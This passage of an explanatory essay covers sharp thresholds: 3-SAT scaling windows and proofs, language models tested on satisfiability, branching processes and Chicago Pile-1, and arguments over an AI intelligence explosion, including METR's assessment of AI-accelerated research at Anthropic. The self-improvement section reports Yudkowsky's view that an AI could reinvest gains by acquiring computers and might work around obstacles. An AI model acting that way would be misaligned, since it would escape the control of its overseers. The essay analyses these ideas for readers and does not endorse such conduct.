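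The problem did not show up in small puzzles because they contained almost no bystanders. By Wilson's formula, only about 8 clauses in a million are bystanders at the 3-SAT threshold. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 427 clauses there, so roughly one puzzle in 300 contains a bystander. For a drop from 90% to 10% satisfiable, Wilson's theorem guarantees a window of at least 0.0012√n clauses, which is about a hundredth of a clause at n = 100 and reaches one clause only at around 700,000 variables. If the true window were n^(1/3) clauses wide, as an exponent of 1.5 would allow, it would not fall below this guaranteed minimum until n was about 3 × 10¹⁷. Wilson chose a definition of bystander that made the proof simple, and a broader one might reduce that number of variables considerably. An exponent of 1.5 may still be a fair description of puzzles with a hundred variables, but it was a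 mistake to treat it as the limiting rate.

The same method did better on 2-SAT. Its estimate rose from 2.6 with up to 500 variables to 2.8 with up to 10,000, and Monasson and colleagues found that further corrections could raise it to 3, the value that Bollobás and colleagues proved. For 3-SAT, the agreement between the two studies was weaker evidence than it looked, because the largest puzzles in the second were only 2.5 times the size of those in the first. The true exponent is still unknown, but the 2026 proof that Gamarnik explains in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* implies that it is at most 6, if it exists.

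Wilson's bound also depends on having bystanders. Perkins describes the symmetric binary perceptron, a simple model of a neural network whose N weights are each +1 or −1 and must satisfy a set of random constraints. Every constraint involves every weight, so none is a bystander. The critical number of constraints grows in proportion to N, but the window stays a fixed number of constraints wide. Its relative width therefore shrinks as 1/N, as fast as at a first-order transition.

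### Measuring at several sizes

Finite-size scaling tests a suspected threshold by measuring the same transition in systems of several sizes and checking whether its window narrows. Suppose that at size 100, the window's width is 10% of the input value at which the transition occurs. At size 10,000, the width would still be 10% if the curve were merely steep or the threshold coarse. It would be 1% if the outcome resembled a vote among independent parts, and 0.1% if the system had a first-order transition between two uniform states. These widths differ enough that even rough data could distinguish the cases.

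Similar exponents are much harder to tell apart. Between 20 and 100 variables, the window narrows 2.9-fold if the exponent is 1.5 and 2.2-fold if it is 2. Effects that matter only in small systems can easily account for that difference. A good data collapse is therefore reasonable evidence that the window narrows over the sizes measured, but much weaker evidence of how fast it will keep narrowing at larger sizes.

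### Why the test is hard to apply to AI models

The test needs a measure of size that can change while the rest of the system stays the same. In a coin trial, the number of coins can change without affecting the chance of heads. Language models have no agreed measure of this kind. The number of parameters is the obvious candidate, but a larger model also learns more from the same text, so changing the size also changes the control parameter. Developers usually increase the training data along with the model, which changes the control parameter further. Each model in such a family then gives only one point on a different curve, which is not enough to measure that curve's width.

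Researchers also have few models at each scale. Kirkpatrick and colleagues could generate 10,000 puzzles for one data point, but Schaeffer and colleagues had only one GPT-3 model at each size. To measure how often training produces a given skill, researchers would have to repeat the training from different random starting points. Twenty runs would give a frequency near 50% with a standard error of 11 percentage points. A study of five model sizes and ten amounts of training, with twenty runs per combination, would need a thousand runs, which is practical for small networks but far too expensive for the largest ones.

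Another problem with comparing published models is that their data and training methods change along with size. The transition in a curve drawn through models from different dates could therefore be narrower or wider for reasons unrelated to size.

Averaging over test questions can also hide a narrowing transition window, as it hid the sudden drops in the loss on individual tokens. Larger models might learn to answer each question more abruptly while the transition in the average benchmark score stays just as wide. Plotting each question separately would help reveal this, given enough runs to estimate a success rate for each.

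A single capability curve, whether smooth or steep, is therefore weak evidence for or against an underlying sharp threshold. In the earlier trial of ten thousand coins, an ordinary logistic curve of the same width matches the results to within about one percentage point. With a million coins, the window would be ten times narrower, while a logistic curve with fixed steepness would not change. Only a measurement at another size, with everything else unchanged, could distinguish the two.

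## Satisfiability thresholds and hard reasoning problems

Random 3-SAT, whose transition window was hard to measure, is also the standard example of a threshold linked to difficult reasoning. Like the earlier 2-SAT puzzles, a 3-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses, but each clause contains three variables, any of which may be negated, as in "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A clause fails only if all three parts are false. To generate a random formula, a computer picks three random variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half. The control parameter is m/n, the number of clauses per variable.

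With only three variables there are eight possible assignments, and each clause rules out exactly one of them. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃).

These clauses rule out the assignments with fewer than two true variables, which leaves four solutions. Three more clauses could remove all of these except "all true", and an eighth, (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃), would make the formula unsatisfiable.

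In a larger formula each clause still rules out an eighth of all assignments, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)^m. This falls below one when there are more than ln 2/ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19 clauses per variable, and large formulas above that ratio almost never have a solution. The actual threshold is lower, near 4.267. With 1,000 variables and 4,800 clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 5 × 10²², yet practically every such formula has none. As with perfect matchings, the average is large only because a few extremely rare cases have enormous numbers of solutions.

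### Easy, hard, easy

Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor in 1991, and David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque in 1992, connected this threshold to solving time. Solving time is short at low densities, peaks near the point where half the formulas are satisfiable, and falls again at high densities. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) shows the same pattern for 75-variable formulas and a standard solver, MiniSat. The median number of choices the solver made peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable.

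The pattern follows from how such solvers work. A solver gives one variable a value, works out which other values this forces, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it goes back and tries another value. With few clauses, solutions are so common that most choices lead to one. With many, contradictions turn up after a few choices, so the solver can discard large parts of the search early. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, but a bad choice may not produce a contradiction until the solver has set many more variables.

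### From a sharp threshold to a fixed one

Friedgut's 1999 theorem shows that the k-SAT threshold is sharp for every clause length k, but it leaves open whether the threshold's location converges as n grows. The location could in principle keep drifting between, say, 4.2 and 4.3, even as the window around it narrows. The satisfiability conjecture is that it converges to a fixed value. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved this in 2015 for all sufficiently large k, and confirmed the values physicists had predicted.

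The remaining cases were proved in 2026. In August, Carenini (2026), in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, lowered the upper bound on the window's width from order n/ln ln n clauses to order n/ln n. According to Zakharov (2026), in *Threshold Existence for Random NAE-k-SAT and Random Hypergraph 2-Colourability*, Carenini then improved this to n^(1/2+1/k), which was enough to prove the conjecture for every k ≥ 3. Ignoring constant factors, the three bounds for 3-SAT with a trillion variables are 30%, 3.6% and 1% of n. OpenAI published a different proof soon afterwards.

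In Gamarnik's account, OpenAI's proof adds random clauses one at a time and defines H as the largest number of clauses at which the formula is still satisfiable. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all k of its variables are frozen and each appears with the sign opposite to its frozen value. If f of the n variables are frozen, this has probability (f/(2n))^k. In the three-variable example with seven clauses, every variable is frozen, so the probability is 1/8.

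The proof first shows that few variables are frozen. If a variable x is frozen, the clauses that don't contain it can be satisfied together, but adding back the other clauses with x deleted from each must make the formula unsatisfiable, since otherwise x could take either value. A shortened clause has only k − 1 variables, so it is more likely than a full clause to eliminate the remaining solutions, but about 2n^(1/k) full clauses are at least as likely to do so, apart from a negligible error. The chance that x is frozen is thus at most roughly the drop in the probability of satisfiability when a small multiple of n^(1/k) clauses is added. That probability can fall by at most one over the whole process, so the drop is small for most values of m. Averaged over the process, the expected number of frozen variables is at most of order n^(1/k), which for 3-SAT with a million variables is about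 a hundred, up to a constant factor.

With so few frozen variables, H can't vary much from one run to the next. A general inequality bounds the variance of H by the sum, over all clauses, of the mean squared change in H when that clause is left out. Each term is at most of order n^(2/k), and the number of clauses is of order n, so the standard deviation of H is at most of order n^(1/2+1/k). For 3-SAT this is n^(5/6), which is negligible relative to n when n is large. For 2-SAT the bound is of order n, which doesn't restrict H, so the argument only works for clauses of at least three variables.

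The remaining step compares formulas of different sizes by splitting the variables into two groups and replacing each clause with one drawn entirely from a single group, chosen with probability proportional to its size. Each new clause is at least as likely as the old one to make the formula unsatisfiable. For example, if 10 of 100 variables are frozen and all 10 are in the same group of 50, a clause drawn from all the variables makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability (10/200)³ = 0.000125. A clause confined to one group does so with probability ½ × (10/100)³ = 0.0005. The general case follows from the convexity of x^k. The undivided formula is therefore at least as likely to be satisfiable as the two groups' separate formulas are to both be satisfiable.

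Since H varies so little, the median density at which satisfiability is lost can't be much lower for the combined system than for the worse of its two parts. Doubling n can therefore lower this median by at most an amount that shrinks as a power of n. These possible drops add up to a small total over all later doublings, so the median can't fall far after it has risen. It is also bounded above, so it must converge. This sum may also explain why Carenini's August bound was slightly too weak. If the error is of order 1/ln n, the j-th doubling contributes about 1/j, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. As Carenini notes, Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari had shown that a window of order n/(ln n)^(1+δ), for any positive δ, would have major consequences for the conjecture.

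OpenAI's proof yields sharpness as a by-product without using Friedgut's theorem, although that theorem covers far more properties. Zakharov extended the method to a version of k-SAT in which the parts of a clause cannot all have the same value. In this version, reversing every variable in a solution gives another solution, so no variable is frozen, and Zakharov instead grouped variables whose values are fixed relative to one another. Gamarnik expects the approach to work for graph colouring too, but the convexity step fails for some problems, such as dividing a sparse network into two equal halves with as few links between them as possible.

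### Where the 3-SAT threshold lies

None of this gives the value for 3-SAT. The estimate of 4.267 comes from the cavity method, a calculation from statistical physics that nobody has made rigorous for clauses of three variables. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) lowers the best upper bound from 4.4898 to 4.268 with a computer-checked proof. The paper predates the general proof, so it still describes convergence as an open question. The best lower bound, 3.52, comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions. The threshold is therefore a fixed number between 3.52 and 4.268, and most of that interval remains because lower bounds are harder to prove.

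Vorobyev's method replaces clauses one by one with constraints on single variables. Two of the three parts of a clause become coin tosses, and if both come up "false", the remaining part must be true. An inequality shows that these replacements, after a correction, give a lower bound on the number of violated clauses. Once only single-variable constraints are left, the bound reduces to a finite calculation with fractions.

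The result is stronger than unsatisfiability, because at 4.268 clauses per variable every assignment violates at least some fixed share of the clauses. Gamarnik points out that just above the threshold there might be densities at which no assignment satisfies every clause, but the best one violates a share that shrinks to zero as the formula grows. For 3-SAT, any such range of densities must end by 4.268.

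### Solutions that algorithms can't find

A solution can exist without an algorithm being able to find it in reasonable time. For long clauses, solutions disappear near 2^k ln 2 clauses per variable. At a much lower density, near (2^k ln k)/k, the set of solutions splits into many clusters, and moving from one cluster to another requires changing many variables at once. For k = 20, these densities are about 727,000 and 157,000. The best algorithm proven to find solutions in polynomial time (a fixed power of n) also works only up to about the lower density.

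Clustering plausibly explains why algorithms fail there, since a method that makes small local changes can get stuck. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) reviews proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail at or before a constant multiple of the clustering density. These results have led researchers to conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better when k is large. A new kind of algorithm could still disprove this conjecture, but it could not change the satisfiability threshold, which is a property of the formulas.

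A related puzzle, XORSAT, has a sharp threshold but is easy to solve. Each clause is an equation that fixes whether an odd or even number of its three variables are true. If there are more equations than variables, at least the excess equations are combinations of others, and each has a 50% chance of contradicting them. With 1,000 variables and 1,010 equations, the chance of a solution is therefore at most 1 in 1,024. The sharp threshold is slightly lower, at about 0.918 equations per variable, and the solutions split into clusters at about 0.82. A computer can still solve any XORSAT puzzle by elimination. For example, if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is odd and x₁ + x₂ + x₄ is even, adding the two shows that x₃ + x₄ is odd. Repeating this takes at most about n³ steps for n variables. 2-SAT also has a sharp threshold, yet a computer can solve it in time proportional to the size of the formula.

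A sharp threshold is therefore not evidence that a problem is hard. Clusters also do not make a problem hard for every algorithm, because elimination never has to move from one solution to another.

### The refuted hypothesis

For two decades, much of the theory of hard problems rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It says that, in the worst case, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive c. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, which also counts the solutions.

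However, the exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives it as n ln ln n/√(ln n), up to a constant factor, and calculates that no algorithm of this type beats existing methods below about 2^6000 variables, whereas the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. OpenAI's algorithm is even further from practical use. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

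The refutation matters mainly for theory. Hundreds of proofs that other problems need a certain amount of time assumed the hypothesis, and they have lost that support. Some problems also gain faster algorithms in principle. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of *vertex cover*, which asks for a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. Nobody knows whether faster algorithms also follow for several problems whose solution must be a connected set of nodes. The natural way to express connectivity in clauses requires about n ln n variables, which add more time than the new algorithms save.

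The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, an older and weaker assumption, has not been refuted. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed positive ε. The new algorithms are far too slow to disprove this claim, because the n/√(ln n) in their exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. Brunner and colleagues also show that the usual way of deriving lower bounds for other problems still works under the weaker assumption. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, the P versus NP question, remains open.

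The refutation does not affect the satisfiability threshold or the peak in solving time, because the hypothesis was about the worst formulas of each size, not random ones. The solvers that produce the peak also work as before.

### Language models on satisfiability problems

Researchers have used random 3-SAT to test whether language models reason or rely on surface cues. For *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), Hazra, Venturato and colleagues generated about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables and presented many of them as the task of choosing a menu to suit everyone's likes and dislikes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities but fell to about 10% accuracy near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was more accurate in this hard region than the other models were in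 the easy ones.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the dip may have a simpler explanation than the difficulty of search. With 10 variables there are only 1,024 assignments. On average, about 71 of them satisfy a formula with 20 clauses, but only about 3 satisfy one with 43 clauses, so a guess is far more likely to succeed at the lower density. Hazra and colleagues found that the other models were more accurate on formulas with more solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions.

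Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas and found no easy-hard-easy pattern. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable. At 75 variables, this answer is almost always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and almost always wrong at 5.5, so accuracy mostly reflected the mix of formulas. The researchers therefore paired unsatisfiable formulas with versions made satisfiable by a small edit, such as negating one variable in one clause, and counted a model as correct only if it judged both versions correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero on this test, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

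On this measure GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished in time, so the 35% figure is very rough. Most models without extended reasoning were below 20% by 25 variables. GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT at 50 variables, which suggests that input length was not the main obstacle. The pairs came from unsatisfiable formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable, which are unusual at larger sizes, so the scores may not carry over to typical formulas at the peak.

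A more direct test is to vary the difficulty for a solver while keeping the density almost constant. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) does this with formulas built from networks. Each link is a variable, and each node requires an odd or an even number of its links to be true. Every link belongs to two nodes, so the counts of true links at all the nodes must add up to an even number. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable if an odd number of nodes require an odd count. Elimination finds this contradiction at once, as in XORSAT, but standard solvers don't use elimination. They need vastly more steps on a highly interconnected network, called an expander, than on a ladder-shaped one. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into up to 51 times as many contradictions on the expander formulas as on the ladder formulas.

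Verma then gave each of three models 243 formulas with 12 to 30 variables. The table shows the models' accuracy on the four main types of formula, with 60 formulas of each type.

| Model | Ladder (easier for solvers) | Expander (harder for solvers) | Random, unsatisfiable | Random, satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 18% | 27% | 92% |
| Llama 4 | 22% | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 30% | 2% | 38% |

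Two models did better on the ladder formulas and one did much worse. With the results pooled across models, the difference was 1.7 percentage points, well within chance. The models did very badly on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which had about six clauses per variable, even though these were the easiest unsatisfiable type for Glucose at larger sizes. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses of five formulas, which leaves the logic unchanged, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%. Llama 4 was wrong on nearly all of them either way.

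This is good evidence that how hard a small formula is for a solver poorly predicts these models' errors on it. The evidence is weaker for larger formulas, because the solver's gap was less than fourfold up to 24 variables and reached 51-fold only at about 60. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026, when an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT.

All these tests vary the formulas, so a dip in accuracy near 4.267 would not show that ability appears suddenly as models grow. Testing for that requires giving the same formulas to models of different sizes. Hazra and colleagues did this with a series of Qwen models trained on R1's outputs, and accuracy generally improved with size.

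## Chain reactions and self-sustaining growth

A chain reaction has a threshold between activity that dies out and activity that keeps itself going. For example, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. As with the infections in the first section, the control parameter is the reproduction number, written m here, and the threshold is at m = 1. Some AI researchers think AI progress could cross a comparable threshold once AI systems are good enough at improving AI.

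### Branching processes

The simplest model of a chain reaction is a branching process, in which each event independently causes a random number of further events, called its offspring. If p_k is the probability of exactly k offspring, the generating function of that number is

f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

This function equals p₀ at s = 0 and rises to 1 at s = 1, where its slope is the mean number of offspring, m.

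Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one event eventually dies out. That happens only if every offspring's chain dies out, and k independent chains all do so with probability q^k. Adding up the cases gives

q = f(q).

q = 1 always solves this equation, but there may be other solutions. To find which one is the extinction probability, let q_n be the probability that the chain has ended by generation n. Then q₀ = 0, and the same reasoning gives q_(n+1) = f(q_n). Because f is increasing, the values q_n never decrease and never exceed any solution, so they converge to the smallest one. The graph of f bends upward, so it meets the line y = s below s = 1 only if its slope at 1 is greater than 1. Extinction is therefore certain when m is 1 or less (unless every event has exactly one offspring), and uncertain when m is greater than 1.

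Suppose each event has two offspring with probability p and none otherwise, so that m = 2p. The equation becomes q = 1 − p + pq², with solutions 1 and (1 − p)/p. At m = 1.01 the smaller solution is 0.98, so only 2% of chains survive forever.

A similar result holds for other processes just above the threshold. If S = 1 − q is the survival probability and σ² is the variance of the number of offspring, expanding f near s = 1 gives

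1 − S ≈ 1 − mS + (σ²/2)S², so S ≈ 2(m − 1)/σ².

The probability of survival rises from zero without a jump, as the giant cluster's share of a random network does. With Poisson offspring, both quantities satisfy the same equation. Uneven offspring numbers make survival less likely. If one event in a hundred has 101 offspring and the rest have none, m is again 1.01, but only about one chain in 5,000 survives.

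Below the threshold, the expected total number of events in a chain is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m). This is 10 at m = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The expected number in generation n is mⁿ:

| Generation | m = 0.99 | m = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 21,000 |

Early data barely distinguish the two cases, even though their long-run outcomes differ greatly. If 1,000 chains start at once and σ² is about 1, the tenth generation has about 904 events on average in one case and 1,105 in the other, but chance typically shifts the actual count in each case by about 100.

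Looking only at chains that last makes the problem worse. In the two-or-none process with m = 0.99, about 1% of chains are still going after 100 generations, and those average 34 events in the 100th generation. With m = 1.01, about 3% are still going, and they average 90. Someone who studies only the surviving chains will see growth from one event to dozens in both cases.

### The first reactor

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite called Chicago Pile-1. They controlled k, the reproduction number of neutrons, with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. If k is below one and stray fissions supply neutrons at a steady rate, each supplied neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, so the neutron level settles at a fixed value. As the team withdrew a rod in six-inch steps,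 the level rose and then settled each time. Before the last withdrawal, of twelve inches, Fermi predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives k during this run as 1.0006, at which output doubles about every 1,155 generations. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom immediately, and if all neutrons had done so, the pile would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. But about 0.6% come later, when the fragments of the split atom decay. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. Growth therefore depended on the delayed neutrons, which lengthened the average generation from roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to a tenth of a second and gave the operators time to react.

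The pile thus had a second threshold, at a k of about 1.006, above which the immediate neutrons could sustain the reaction alone. Raising k by another 0.6% would have made the doubling time over a thousand times shorter. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the run was safe because Fermi understood these rules beforehand. This is a fair reading, because nobody could have located the second threshold from the settled levels below k = 1 without knowing about delayed neutrons. Those levels grew as 1/(1 − k), so they could be used to anticipate only the first threshold.

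### From neutrons to intelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, asks how much further improvement an AI would get by reinvesting its gains in improving itself. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* clarifies that the comparison is with a nuclear pile becoming critical, not with the leap in explosive power from ordinary to nuclear bombs.

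In one of three possibilities Yudkowsky describes, k is well below one and improvement fizzles out. The argument is that most search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so an amount of work w yields a return of only log(w), and reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the return to only 6.915.

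If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth without a sudden break. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though intelligent people were reinvesting their discoveries throughout. Replacing brains with computers need not change this, and no single AI would matter much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had not confirmed the description. Hanson still expected fast change, with the world economy eventually doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.

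Yudkowsky himself argues that k would be far above one and generations would be short. He starts from human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time to produce each large gain in intelligence. He observes that people have never been able to use the benefits of farming, science or computers to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in its own hardware and algorithms. It could do so quickly, by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories. He concludes that its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history.

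The evolutionary premise is the weakest because it compares only a few intervals and concerns natural selection, not engineers who may be using up the easiest ideas. Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". The premise about brains is stronger because it identifies a real difference between AI and earlier technology. But it shows only that a new feedback loop exists, not that the loop's return is greater than one.

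Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will probably come before one that is excellent at it, so progress should already have sped up before the excellent one arrives. The branching model partly supports this, because growth just above the threshold is slow if m rises gradually. However, Chicago Pile-1 shows that a small further rise in m can make growth very fast if generations also become much shorter. Which case AI resembles depends on how quickly m rises and how long each round of improvement takes.

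Yudkowsky writes that he is not arguing by analogy, and he points out that an AI, unlike a brick, might try to get around an obstacle. The comparison also omits an effect that a mathematical model of AI research has to include. An improvement in AI can make the next one easier or harder to find, whereas a neutron doesn't make the next atom harder to split.

### A growth model with a threshold

Economists model research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, it is

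(1/A)·dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ.

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort, which is below one if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, and that software A times as efficient provides A times as much effort. Replacing I with A, and writing φ for 1 − β, gives

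dA/dt = cA^(φ+λ).

The exponent φ measures how existing progress affects further progress. Starting from A = 1, the solution for a total exponent s = φ + λ other than one is

A = (1 − (s − 1)ct)^(−1/(s − 1)).

If s is below one, A grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential. If s equals one, A grows exponentially. If s is above one, the bracket reaches zero at t = 1/((s − 1)c) and A becomes infinite. The table uses a value of c that would double A in a year if the initial growth rate held.

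| Years | s = 0.8 | s = 1 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 370 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |

For s = 1.2, the model reaches infinity after 7.2 years. No real technology can do that, so the equation must fail earlier, when progress meets some limit that the equation leaves out. Crossing the threshold doesn't immediately make growth fast. With s = 1.01 and the same starting rate, the model would take 144 years to diverge.

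This threshold depends partly on how people measure technology. Measuring A² instead of A changes the exponent but leaves it on the same side of one. Measuring the logarithm of A turns exponential growth into linear growth, which has an exponent of zero. Erdil and colleagues recommend a scale on which exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponentially growing technology. Software efficiency, the reduction in computing needed for the same result, is a natural candidate.

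### Is the return above one?

The exponent φ + λ is above one exactly when r = λ/β is above one. If effort and technology both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. We can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort. If software efficiency grew by 60% a year while research effort grew by 40%, r would be 1.5.

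In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) make this comparison with data from several areas of computing, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. For example, they cite OpenAI's finding that the computing needed to run image-recognition systems of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above one. Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities are guesses informed by a model.

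Erdil and colleagues give reasons to doubt any precise estimate of r. Researchers may not know which inputs matter, or whether to count the people working on one program or everyone in the field. When a field is new, the narrower count can grow much faster, which lowers the estimate. In many cases researchers can't rule out that research effort has no effect, because no available measure of effort improves the model's fit. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the chess program Stockfish suddenly improved in 2020 after its developers added neural networks. A smooth growth equation cannot describe such a jump.

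Computing power is the most important omitted input. Suppose, in the example above, that the computing power available for experiments grew by 120% a year and mattered as much as the number of researchers. Total effort would have grown by 80%, the average of 40% and 120%, and r would be 0.75 instead of 1.5. An explosion on fixed hardware would also be harder to start, because software A times as efficient would provide A times as much labour but no extra hardware. Total effort would rise only as √A, so growth would accelerate only if r were above two.

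Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training, so researchers can run more of them on the same hardware. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per unit of AI labour, total effort again rises in proportion to A, and the condition is again that r exceeds one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show which ideas will work in the largest models. If they can't, extra AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for computers.

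Training time is a separate obstacle, since each new model can take months to train. Like the wait for delayed neutrons, this can slow growth without stopping it. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs, which would speed up each round of improvement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct public evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not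 have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit about equally well. The problem of units arises again here because a pooled index has no natural scale for measuring speed.

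Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the first is correct, part of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI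 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR's access makes its judgement worth taking seriously, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

Well-specified tasks are also only part of research. METR separately asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If humans still have to choose what to study, that choice will eventually become the main constraint as coding and testing get faster.

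### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

AI can speed up research a great deal without making progress self-sustaining. In a pile, each neutron from outside leads to a total of two at k = 0.5 and ten at k = 0.9, but in both cases the reaction stops if the outside supply stops. Human researchers could play the role of the outside supply, with AI multiplying the results of their work.

A single improvement in research tools would speed up progress only temporarily in Jones's model. Suppose research effort grows by 40% a year and λ is one half. A tool that permanently multiplies effort by four doubles the rate of progress at first. But researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner, and the rate falls to 1.7 times its old value after one year, 1.4 after three and 1.2 after five.

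In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If software previously contributed between half and two thirds of progress, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a threefold speed-up needs nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the doubling initially required four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas get harder to find, the help must keep growing to maintain the new pace, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

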